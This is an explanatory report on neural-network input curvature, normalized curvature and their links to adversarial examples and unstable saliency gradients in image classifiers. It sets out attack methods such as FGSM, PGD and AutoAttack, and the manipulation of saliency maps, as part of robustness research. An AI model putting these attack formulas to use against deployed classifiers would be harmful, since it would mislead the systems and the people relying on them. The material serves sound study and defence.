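# Curvature of neural networks as a measure of non-linearity, and its link to adversarial examples and unstable gradients

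## What are curvature, adversarial examples and unstable gradients?

The curvature of a neural network is the rate at which its slopes change as its input changes. A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so its curvature is zero, and the higher the curvature, the further the network is from linear. Interest in curvature comes from two faults in image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that a change too small for a person to notice can change the label a network gives to a picture. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that a similar change can greatly alter the explanation of a label without changing the label itself.

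### From a picture to a loss

An image classifier receives a picture as a vector of numbers. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, has three colour values per pixel and so 3,072 numbers. The network passes this vector through a series of layers to produce one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A plain layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a fixed one-dimensional function, the activation, to each entry of the result. Without activations, the layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, so all the non-linearity between picture and logits in a plain network comes from the activations.

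Training also needs a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

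The classic activation is the ReLU, max(0, t), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. It consists of two straight pieces with a kink between them. Its second derivative is zero on either side and does not exist at the kink, which is awkward for anyone who wants to study curvature. Softplus is the smooth substitute:

softplus(t) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βt))

The parameter β sets how sharply softplus bends. At t = 0, where ReLU is zero, softplus equals 0.69 for β = 1 and 0.0007 for β = 1000. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) used β = 1000 in its baseline network so that the network would behave almost like a ReLU network but have second derivatives. Vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, already use a smooth activation called GELU by default.

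### The input gradient and the input Hessian

The input gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the network's output or loss with respect to each input number. The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. A function of two inputs is enough to see both at work:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − ½x₂²

Its gradient is (2x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ − x₂), which is (4, 1) at the point (1, 1). Near that point, f rises four times as fast along x₁ as along x₂. The Hessian has the rows (2, 2) and (2, −1). Moving the input by (0.2, 0.1), to (1.2, 1.1), changes the gradient to (4.6, 1.3). This change of (0.6, 0.3) is three times the step, and no other direction gives a larger factor. A step along (1, −2), for instance, changes the gradient by only twice the step's length.

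That largest factor, 3, is the spectral norm of the Hessian. For a symmetric matrix such as a Hessian, it equals the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, here √13, or about 3.61. It is never smaller than the spectral norm because it combines the stretching in every direction, while the spectral norm measures only the largest stretch. Srinivas and colleagues divide the spectral norm by the length of the gradient to get the normalized curvature.

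The same example shows why curvature measures distance from linearity. For the step (0.2, 0.1), a linear estimate from the gradient at (1, 1) gives a rise in f of 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.9, but the true rise is 0.975. The difference of 0.075 comes entirely from the Hessian and grows with the square of the step length.

For a CIFAR-10 network, the input Hessian is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, with over nine million entries for each image. It also depends on which output is differentiated. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the input, so their Hessian is exactly zero within each linear piece, as *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) points out. Their gradient still jumps at the boundaries between pieces. The Hessian of the loss is generally not zero even within a piece, because softmax and the logarithm are curved.

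A related number, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the output can change, rather than how much the gradient can. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. For multiplication by a matrix, it is the matrix's spectral norm. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1, and the constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper limits for the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, an early image network, and got values between 2.75 and 11, whose product is roughly 790,000. The network's true constant can be much lower than this product. They warned that a large limit does not prove that a small harmful change to the input exists, although a small enough limit rules one out. A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't imply curvature, since the function 1000x has a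 constant of 1000 but no curvature.

### Derivatives in the input and derivatives in the weights

The loss depends on both the input picture and the weights. Training adjusts the weights using the derivatives with respect to them. Curvature here concerns the derivatives with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. For example, if a network has one weight w, one input x and the loss (wx − y)², the second derivative of the loss is 2w² with respect to the input and 2x² with respect to the weight. When w = 10 and x = 0.1, these are 200 and 0.02.

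A "Hessian" may therefore measure curvature in the input or in the weights. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses a Hessian with respect to the weights, as in research on whether training has ended in a "sharp" or a "flat" minimum. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, proved a link between the two: under idealized assumptions about how training settles down, a larger learning rate tends to lower curvature in the input as well as in the weights. But a bound on one does not necessarily bound the other. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) contains a counterexample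 in which a robustness guarantee derived only from flatness in the weights fails by a factor of more than 210.

### Adversarial examples and how to make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. If the network classifies a picture x correctly, an adversarial example is any valid picture within a distance ε of x that the network puts in another class. A small ε is a proxy for the two pictures looking the same to a person.

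The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

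Researchers usually measure the size of the change with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, about 0.03, gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 but an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. A robustness figure therefore means little without the norm and the radius. Common test settings for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

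The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as if it were linear around the picture and asked which change within an ℓ∞ limit would raise it most. Since every pixel value may move by ε regardless of the others, the answer is to move each one the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

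x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If the function f above were a loss, FGSM with ε = 0.1 would move the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and raise the loss from 2.5 to 3.025, compared with a linear estimate of 3.0. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes to all inputs, and the best step for a linear loss is then in the direction of the gradient.

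Small changes to each pixel are enough because their effects add up. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step changes its output by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight size, though each pixel changes by only about 3% of its range. On MNIST, with a larger ε of 0.25, FGSM made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

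A single step relies on the gradient staying roughly the same along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point within the allowed distance of the picture and then repeat the following: compute the input gradient at the current point, take a small step that raises the loss, and, if the step has left the allowed region, project back to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ limit the projection just clips each pixel value to within ε of its original. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative loss.)

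The effect of repeating the attack step depends on the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM, 0.5% under PGD with seven steps, and 0.2% under PGD with twenty. If the loss had been exactly linear in the input, one step would have reduced accuracy as much as twenty.

### Testing a defence and training one

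Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack of a stated size. It can overestimate the network's robustness but not underestimate it, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed. Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests kept 79.67% accuracy against an attack that used the cross-entropy loss, but its true robust accuracy was at most 40.22%.

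They built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. The network fails on a picture if any of the four succeeds. The attacks need no tuning, which removes one temptation for researchers to test their own defences gently. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Its designers proposed it as a minimum test.

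Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

minimize over the weights θ: the average of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner step, the weights stay fixed and PGD uses derivatives with respect to the input to search for the change δ that raises the loss most on each training picture x with label y. In the outer step, the altered pictures stay fixed and an ordinary training update uses derivatives with respect to the weights to lower the loss on them. Because the weights have changed, the next round needs new adversarial examples, and generating them accounts for most of the method's extra computation. In the original tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks. In 2020, AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from the same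 group to 44%, a small correction compared with others in that evaluation.

Defending against adversarial examples remains an open problem. The main training-time defences that *T-VSS* (2026) lists for models that process both images and text are still adversarial training and its extensions. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack that fools such models through their image-processing part alone. *Position* (2025), which assesses the whole field, concludes that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, often because of loose evaluation.

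### Unstable gradients

Besides their use in attacks, input gradients can be used to make a saliency map, which colours each pixel by the size of its derivative to show which pixels the prediction is most sensitive to. A doctor might look at such a map to see which part of a scan led a network to classify it as malignant. In this report, gradients are unstable when they differ greatly between nearly identical inputs.

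Ghorbani and colleagues produced pairs of pictures that look identical and receive the same label but have very different maps. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new map in advance. They made barely visible changes to a photograph of a dog until its map matched that of a cat photograph. In their main tests, the predicted class never changed and the network's output typically moved by about a thousandth, so checking the prediction would not have revealed the tampering.

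Unstable input gradients are a separate problem from the vanishing and exploding gradients described in deep learning textbooks. Those make training difficult because the derivatives used to update the early layers' weights shrink towards zero or grow out of control as they pass back through many layers. Unstable input gradients can occur in a network that trained without trouble. For example, if the gradient is (3, 0) at one input and (0, 3) at a neighbouring input, it has neither vanished nor exploded, but explanations based on the two gradients highlight different pixels.

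Srinivas and colleagues claim that high curvature makes a network easier to fool and makes its input gradients unreliable as explanations. On the first claim, they argue that a small gradient at the picture itself offers little protection if the gradient grows quickly nearby. This is a case of gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. The claim about explanations is close to true by definition, since curvature is the rate at which input gradients change, but how large the effect is in real networks is an open question. The claim about fooling is more contentious. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that being close to linear around the data protects a network.

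## How is the non-linearity of a network measured?

Researchers need a measure of non-linearity to determine whether networks are too linear or not linear enough. The obvious candidate is the norm of the input Hessian, which for a smooth function is zero everywhere only if the function is linear plus a constant.

### Dividing the Hessian by the gradient

The Hessian norm also depends on how steep the function is. Multiplying a function by k multiplies its gradient and its Hessian by k, but leaves its shape unchanged. The earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − ½x₂², has a Hessian norm of 3 and a gradient of length 4.12 at the point (1, 1). For 10f the figures are 30 and 41.2. This matters in practice because robust networks tend to have short gradients, so their Hessian norms would be small even if they were no closer to linear. Srinivas and colleagues proposed normalized curvature to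 separate the two properties:

C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖₂ / (‖∇f(x)‖₂ + ε)

The numerator is the spectral norm of the Hessian, and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. At (1, 1), C is about 0.73 for both f and 10f.

The two measures can rank networks differently. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained one network with a penalty on long gradients and another with their own low-curvature design. The network with the gradient penalty had the lower average Hessian norm (777 against 1,144) but the higher normalized curvature (89 against 70), because its gradients were less than half as long.

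Taylor's theorem shows what the ratio controls. For a step δ of length r,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀ∇²f(z)δ

for some point z on the line between x and x + δ. The last term is the error of the linear estimate, and its size is at most ½r²‖∇²f(z)‖₂. If the Hessian barely changes along the step, its value at x will do, and dividing by the gradient length gives

|error| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ ½ C(x) r²

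For a step of length r, a linear estimate can predict a change of at most r‖∇f(x)‖₂, and its error is at most ½C(x)r times this maximum. In the example, the step (0.2, 0.1) has length 0.224 and an error of 0.075, which is 8.1% of the largest predictable change. The bound is also 8.1%, because the step lies along the direction in which the Hessian stretches most.

Over a longer step the gradient itself may grow. The logarithm of its length changes at a rate of at most C, so if C never exceeds C_max on the way, the gradient grows by a factor of at most exp(C_max·r). The bound then becomes ½C_max·r²·exp(C_max·r). (Srinivas and colleagues print r instead of r² in their main text, but the proof in their appendix has the square.)

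Normalized curvature, C, is measured in units of inverse distance, and 1/C is roughly the distance over which the gradient can change by as much as its own length. The standard CIFAR-100 network of Srinivas and colleagues had an average C of 271, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.004. The usual ℓ2 attack radius is 0.5, which is far larger.

The ratio is unreliable where the gradient is nearly zero. For x², the ratio without ε is 1/|x|, which grows without limit towards the minimum even though the second derivative is 2 everywhere. With ε, the ratio at the minimum is 2/ε, which depends on an arbitrary constant. The cross-entropy loss causes less trouble because it flattens out like exp(−x) as the network assigns more probability to the right answer, so its first and second derivatives shrink together. Even for this loss, C falls towards zero once the gradient is much smaller than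 ε, regardless of the function's shape.

### Kinks and the choice of scale

The logits of a ReLU network bend only at the kinks between linear pieces. Their Hessian is zero everywhere else, so it doesn't measure the bending, however many pieces the network has. Dombrowski and colleagues had this problem when they searched for pictures with a chosen saliency map, because the search needed the map's derivative, which was zero. They ran the search on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, then tested the resulting pictures on the original.

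Softplus spreads each kink over a short interval. Its second derivative peaks at β/4 and falls to nearly zero within a few multiples of 1/β. With β = 1000, it is 250 at t = 0 but only about 0.05 at t = 0.01. A larger β makes the peak taller and narrower, but the area under it stays at 1 because the slope always rises from 0 to 1. The Hessian of a nearly-ReLU network therefore depends heavily on β and on whether any unit's input is within a few thousandths of its kink.

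The alternative is to compare gradients at two separate points. For a direction v and a distance h,

∇²f(x)v ≈ (∇f(x + hv) − ∇f(x)) / h

Textbooks let the step size h shrink to zero, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately keep it finite because an attacker moves the image a certain distance, and the loss's behaviour over that whole distance matters. The estimate can change with h, so a curvature figure from finite differences means little unless h is given too. For example, a single ReLU at t = −0.1 has a second derivative of 0, and the estimate with h = 0.05 is also 0. With h = 0.3 the step crosses the kink and the estimate is 3.3, while with h = 1 it is 1.

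Some conclusions hold for a wide range of h. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) uses input curvature to study which pictures a network memorizes. It mainly uses h = 0.001 with ten random directions, and its results held for values of h up to 0.1. Each direction has entries of 1 or −1, so these values give steps of length 0.06 to 5.5 on a CIFAR-sized picture.

### Finding the largest eigenvalue without the matrix

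For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for networks trained on the ImageNet dataset, the input Hessian has nearly 23 billion entries. Finite differences can approximate the product of the Hessian with a vector v without building the full matrix. For smooth networks, differentiating the number ∇f(x)·v with respect to x, with v held fixed, gives the product ∇²f(x)v exactly. This takes about as much computation as a gradient.

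Power iteration uses such products to estimate the largest eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of v along the dominant eigenvector more than the rest, so v turns towards that eigenvector and vᵀ∇²f(x)v approaches its eigenvalue. For the Hessian of the example, starting from (1, 0), the first four estimates are 2, 2.5, 2.77 and 2.89. After ten multiplications the estimate is 2.9996, and the true value is 3. Convergence is slower when the two largest eigenvalues are close in absolute value.

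*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) and *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) apply the same procedure to the Hessian with respect to the weights. In *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) used a similar method for the input Hessian, moving step by step towards the unit vector that the Hessian stretches most. Ten steps gave them a good enough approximation for training.

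Averaging over random vectors v summarizes the whole matrix with less computation. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖∇²f(x)v‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, and the average of vᵀ∇²f(x)v is the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. Researchers use "curvature" for all of these, but one can be large while another is small. In the example, the squared Frobenius norm is 13 but the trace is only 1, because the eigenvalues, 3 and −2, partly cancel.

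### The two parts of the loss Hessian

In a smooth network, the curvature of the loss comes from the logits as well as from softmax and the logarithm. Write z_k for the logits, p_k for the probabilities, and y_k for 1 on the correct class and 0 on the others. J is the matrix whose rows are the logits' input gradients. The chain rule gives

∇²L = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_k (p_k − y_k)∇²z_k

The first part depends on the logits' gradients and has no negative eigenvalues. The second part is a sum of the logits' Hessians, each weighted by the error in the corresponding predicted probability. This second part is zero inside each linear piece of a ReLU network. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) extends this result to any network whose layers are locally linear plus a constant.

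That leaves a formula simple enough to evaluate exactly. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) used it to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors for an ImageNet network in about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card. The first part also has fewer non-zero eigenvalues than there are classes, so for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero. This fits the measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found only a few large eigenvalues on that dataset.

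In smooth networks, either part can be the larger one. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) measured both, averaged over random directions. In a network of depth 24, the first part contributed 0.0535 and the second −0.0003. At depth 32, the first part was slightly smaller, at 0.0463, but the second was 0.0694, so the total more than doubled. Computing only the first part would have wrongly ranked the depth-24 network higher.

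With two classes, the decomposition also shows what normalized curvature measures when f is the loss. Let m be the correct class's logit minus the other one, and p the probability of the correct class. Then

∇L = −(1 − p)∇m

∇²L = (1 − p)(p ∇m∇mᵀ − ∇²m)

The factor 1 − p cancels when one is divided by the other. Leaving out ε,

C = ‖p ∇m∇mᵀ − ∇²m‖₂ / ‖∇m‖₂

If the logits are exactly linear, ∇²m is zero and C equals p‖∇m‖₂. The loss of a linear classifier therefore has non-zero normalized curvature, and doubling the logits roughly doubles this curvature wherever the classifier is confident. Dividing by the gradient removes the scale of the loss but not the scale of the logits. The linear classifier is also a counterexample to a remark by Srinivas and colleagues, in an appendix, that the loss always has lower normalized curvature than the logits, because its logits have zero curvature.

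### Training pictures and test pictures

Srinivas and colleagues noticed something odd when they compared pictures from the training set with pictures the network had never seen. In their standard network, both the average gradient length and the average Hessian norm were about 13 times as large on test pictures. Normalized curvature differed by only 2.5%. Across the four kinds of network they compared, gradients were 12 to 23 times as long on test pictures and Hessian norms 11 to 13 times as large, while normalized curvature differed by 2% to 15%. (These multiples take the published differences as fractions of the training values. The printed formula divides by the test values, which could not produce differences this large.)

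They did not explain why the ratio was stable, but the two-class formulas suggest a reason. By the end of training, a network gives the right label a probability p close to 1 on its training pictures, so 1 − p is tiny. On test pictures p is usually lower, and this network got nearly a quarter of them wrong. The factor 1 − p appears in both norms and cancels in the ratio. Suppose p is 0.999 on a training picture and 0.987 on a test picture, with the same locally linear logits around both. The gradient and the Hessian are then 13 times as large on the test picture, while C changes by about 1%.

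If this explanation is right, the large gaps come mostly from confidence, and the ratio is stable because it does not depend on confidence. The explanation also requires the logits to have similar slopes and Hessians around both kinds of picture. Srinivas and colleagues did not report measurements of these, so it remains a conjecture.

Later work has confirmed the gap in unnormalized curvature and put it to use. In *Curvature Clues* (2024), Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy found that ImageNet networks have higher input curvature on test pictures than on training pictures. They argue that training places the training pictures in flat regions of the loss, while test pictures lie slightly outside those regions. They used the difference to guess whether a picture had been in the training set, and on CIFAR-100 their method beat earlier ones with about 5,000 or more training pictures.

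In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the same gap in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. On a set of face pictures, curvature was similar on training and held-out data at first, then diverged when the model began to reproduce its training pictures at a faster rate. On ImageNet, the held-out loss kept falling, so it did not indicate memorization. The curvature of an individual picture did not predict how often the model would copy it. Neither Sule and colleagues nor Ravikumar and colleagues divide curvature by the gradient, so their results do not explain the stable ratio.

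### Boundaries, global limits and higher derivatives

Geometers have their own way of dividing a Hessian by a gradient. The decision boundary between two classes is the surface where their logits are equal, so where F, the difference between the logits, is zero. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed how much this surface bends in a direction v that lies along it:

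κ = vᵀ∇²F v / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖)

For a circle of radius R, with F = x₁² + x₂² − R², this gives 1/R. The largest and smallest values over directions along the surface are principal curvatures, and no principal curvature can exceed the normalized curvature of F at the same point (without the ε). Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of two small networks' decision boundaries at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On average, the boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and strongly curved in a few. The same quantity appears in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), where some principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth. Dombrowski and colleagues use the principal curvatures of surfaces of equal network output to bound how far an explanation can shift.

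Multiplying all the logits by the same number does not move the decision boundary, so principal curvature avoids the scale problem that normalized curvature has when computed on the loss. But it does not measure non-linearity at right angles to the surface, which is the direction a gradient-following attack moves in. For example, exp(x₁) is non-linear, but its lines of equal value are straight, so their principal curvature is zero.

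These measures are all taken at particular points, whereas the curvature constant is a single number that covers every possible input. It is the largest ratio of change in the network's derivative to change in its input. It is infinite for a ReLU network with any kink, and it scales with the output, as the plain Hessian norm does. Researchers calculate an upper bound on it from the network's layers, because no sample of pictures can establish a maximum over all inputs. Mustafa and colleagues use a local version in their theory, the largest Hessian norm within a given distance of one picture.

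*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) proposes measuring non-linearity by how quickly the norms of a function's successive derivatives grow. In practice, λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to log‖Dⁿf‖ against n, usually for n from 1 to 4. Each differentiation of sin(ωx) multiplies its amplitude by ω, so λ is log ω, and higher frequencies give higher values. Multiplying f by a constant doesn't change λ, because it adds the same amount to every logarithm. Between the first and second derivatives, the slope is the logarithm of the Hessian norm over the gradient norm, so λ extends normalized curvature to higher orders. Like normalized curvature, λ depends on the units of the input. Expressing pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 lowers λ by about 5.5.

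Poschl equates λ with −log R, where R is the distance within which a function's power series converges, but this is correct only if one first divides the nth derivative by n!. Without this division, λ is infinite for 1/(1 − x), because the nth derivative at zero is n!, which outgrows any exponential. But R is 1, so −log R is 0. The paper contains both values.

The experiments are small, and their results are mixed. On Two Moons, a toy problem with points in two interlocking crescents, λ had no significant correlation with test error across 40 networks trained on clean data. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, λ rose by roughly another 40% after the test error had stopped improving, possibly because the network was fitting the wrong labels. The estimate of λ also depended on the number of derivatives used, averaging 1.39 with three, 1.63 with four and 1.82 with five. On MNIST, λ fell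 as the share of wrong labels grew, from about −3.0 with clean labels to −4.5 with 40% wrong.

Poschl also trained MNIST networks with a penalty on the first four derivatives, and compared them with networks trained by sharpness-aware minimization, a method that seeks flat regions in the weights. Accuracy was practically the same, at 99.27% and 99.31%. The penalized networks' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with an average calibration error of 0.0029 against 0.0040, but training took 2.7 times as long. None of the experiments tested for either problem, so it is unknown whether λ predicts vulnerability to adversarial examples or unstable gradients.

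## Why does high curvature make a network easier to fool?

The first widely accepted explanation of adversarial examples was that networks curve too little. Even a linear function of thousands of pixel values can have adversarial examples, because thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in its output. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argued that explaining adversarial examples did not require the tiny pockets proposed earlier by Szegedy and colleagues, who had guessed that the strong non-linearity of deep networks makes such pockets possible. In their account, the pockets contain the adversarial examples and are scattered densely among ordinary pictures, as rational numbers are among the real numbers.

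### The case that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues' evidence came from FGSM, which relies on the loss being nearly linear along its single step. With ε = 0.25, it made a classifier without hidden layers misclassify 99.9% of MNIST digits. The error rate of a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The same step also fooled deep networks, which suggested that they too are nearly linear over that distance. The researchers thought this was because designers choose units like the ReLU for their linear behaviour, which makes networks easier to train.

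Later work proved a version of the claim for networks with random weights. In a linear function w·x, if the weight vector w points in a random direction and the dimension d is large, w and x are almost at right angles, so |w·x| is only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Moving x by about ‖x‖/√d against the gradient can therefore change the sign of a positive output. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with d = 3,072, that distance is 1.8% of the picture's norm.

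Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) that random ReLU networks of fixed depth behave the same way, provided no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The gradient hardly changes over the distance an attacker needs to move the input, so the linear calculation still applies. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) had already covered the two-layer case, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result beyond ReLU. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) that one gradient step also fools networks after "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks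 are still this close to linear after ordinary training.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had meanwhile disputed the linear explanation. They pointed out that adding pixels increases the effect of the attack, but also increases the output w·x that the attack has to overcome. When they enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier was no easier to fool, and the necessary changes were just as visible as before. Their argument assumes that the weights line up with the pictures. With random weights, most of the terms in w·x cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so the effect of the attack grows faster than the output as pictures get larger. The two results therefore don't conflict.

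Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. They trained it on images whose left half is noise and whose right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight every pixel in the right half equally. To change its answer, an attacker has to shift the right half past mid-grey, and by then a person would change their answer too. A linear classifier is therefore easy to fool only if it is also steep in directions that people ignore.

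### The smallest step that fools a quadratic loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2018. After adversarial training, their networks were robust and had a loss closer to linear around the data. CURE, a penalty on curvature alone, also made networks more robust. To explain why, they calculated the smallest step that fools a network whose loss is exactly quadratic around a picture.

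Suppose there are two classes and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The network is right as long as p is above one half, so as long as the loss is below log 2, or about 0.69. Let c be the margin, the amount by which the loss can still rise before the label flips. Let g be the input gradient, H the input Hessian, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, which they assume is not negative. A step r fools the network if

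g·r + ½ rᵀHr ≥ c

For a step of length α, the gradient term is at most ‖g‖α and the curvature term at most ½να². No step can succeed unless ‖g‖α + ½να² reaches c. Solving this quadratic equation for α gives a lower bound on the length of the smallest fooling step r*:

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

For an upper bound, it is enough to find one step that works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues step along u, the unit eigenvector that belongs to ν, in whichever direction the gradient raises the loss. The gradient then contributes |g·u|α and the curvature ½να², so

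‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

With a gradient of length 1 and a margin of 1, the lower bound takes these values:

| Curvature ν | Lower bound on fooling distance | Rise in loss from gradient | Rise in loss from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The formula divides by zero at ν = 0, but its limit there is c/‖g‖, the distance for a linear loss. The first few units of curvature shorten the distance the most. Raising ν from 0 to 4 halves it, and raising ν from 4 to 24 halves it again. When ν is large, the distance is roughly √(2c/ν), so it halves each time ν quadruples.

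The paper also gives a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, but it is useful only when the curvature is slight. In the example, it is −7 at ν = 4.

The upper and lower bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and u averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. In the example with ν = 4, a cosine of 0.43 puts the smallest fooling step between 0.50 and 0.61, and a cosine of 0.90 puts it between 0.50 and 0.52. The loss thus also bends upwards strongly in the direction that raises it fastest, which helps an attacker.

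### Where curvature overtakes the gradient

The gradient term ‖g‖r grows in proportion to the step length r, and the curvature term ½νr² grows with its square. They are equal at r = 2‖g‖/ν. If ν is also the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, then ν/‖g‖ is the normalized curvature C (leaving out its small constant ε), and the crossover is at

r = 2/C

For shorter steps the gradient matters more, and for longer ones the curvature does. Writing d for c/‖g‖, the fooling distance of a linear loss, turns the lower bound into

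‖r*‖ ≥ (√(1 + 2Cd) − 1) / C

If d is far below 2/C, the bound is close to d and curvature hardly matters. If d is far above 2/C, the bound is close to √(2d/C), and a network that seems safe based on a linear estimate may not be.

For the standard CIFAR-100 network of Srinivas and colleagues, the crossover distance is about 0.007. Their lowest-curvature network, which combined the low-curvature design with a gradient-norm penalty, had an average C of 25, which puts the crossover at 0.08. Both distances are well below the usual ℓ2 attack radius of 0.5, so curvature would dominate attacks of that size if the Hessian stayed constant over the whole step.

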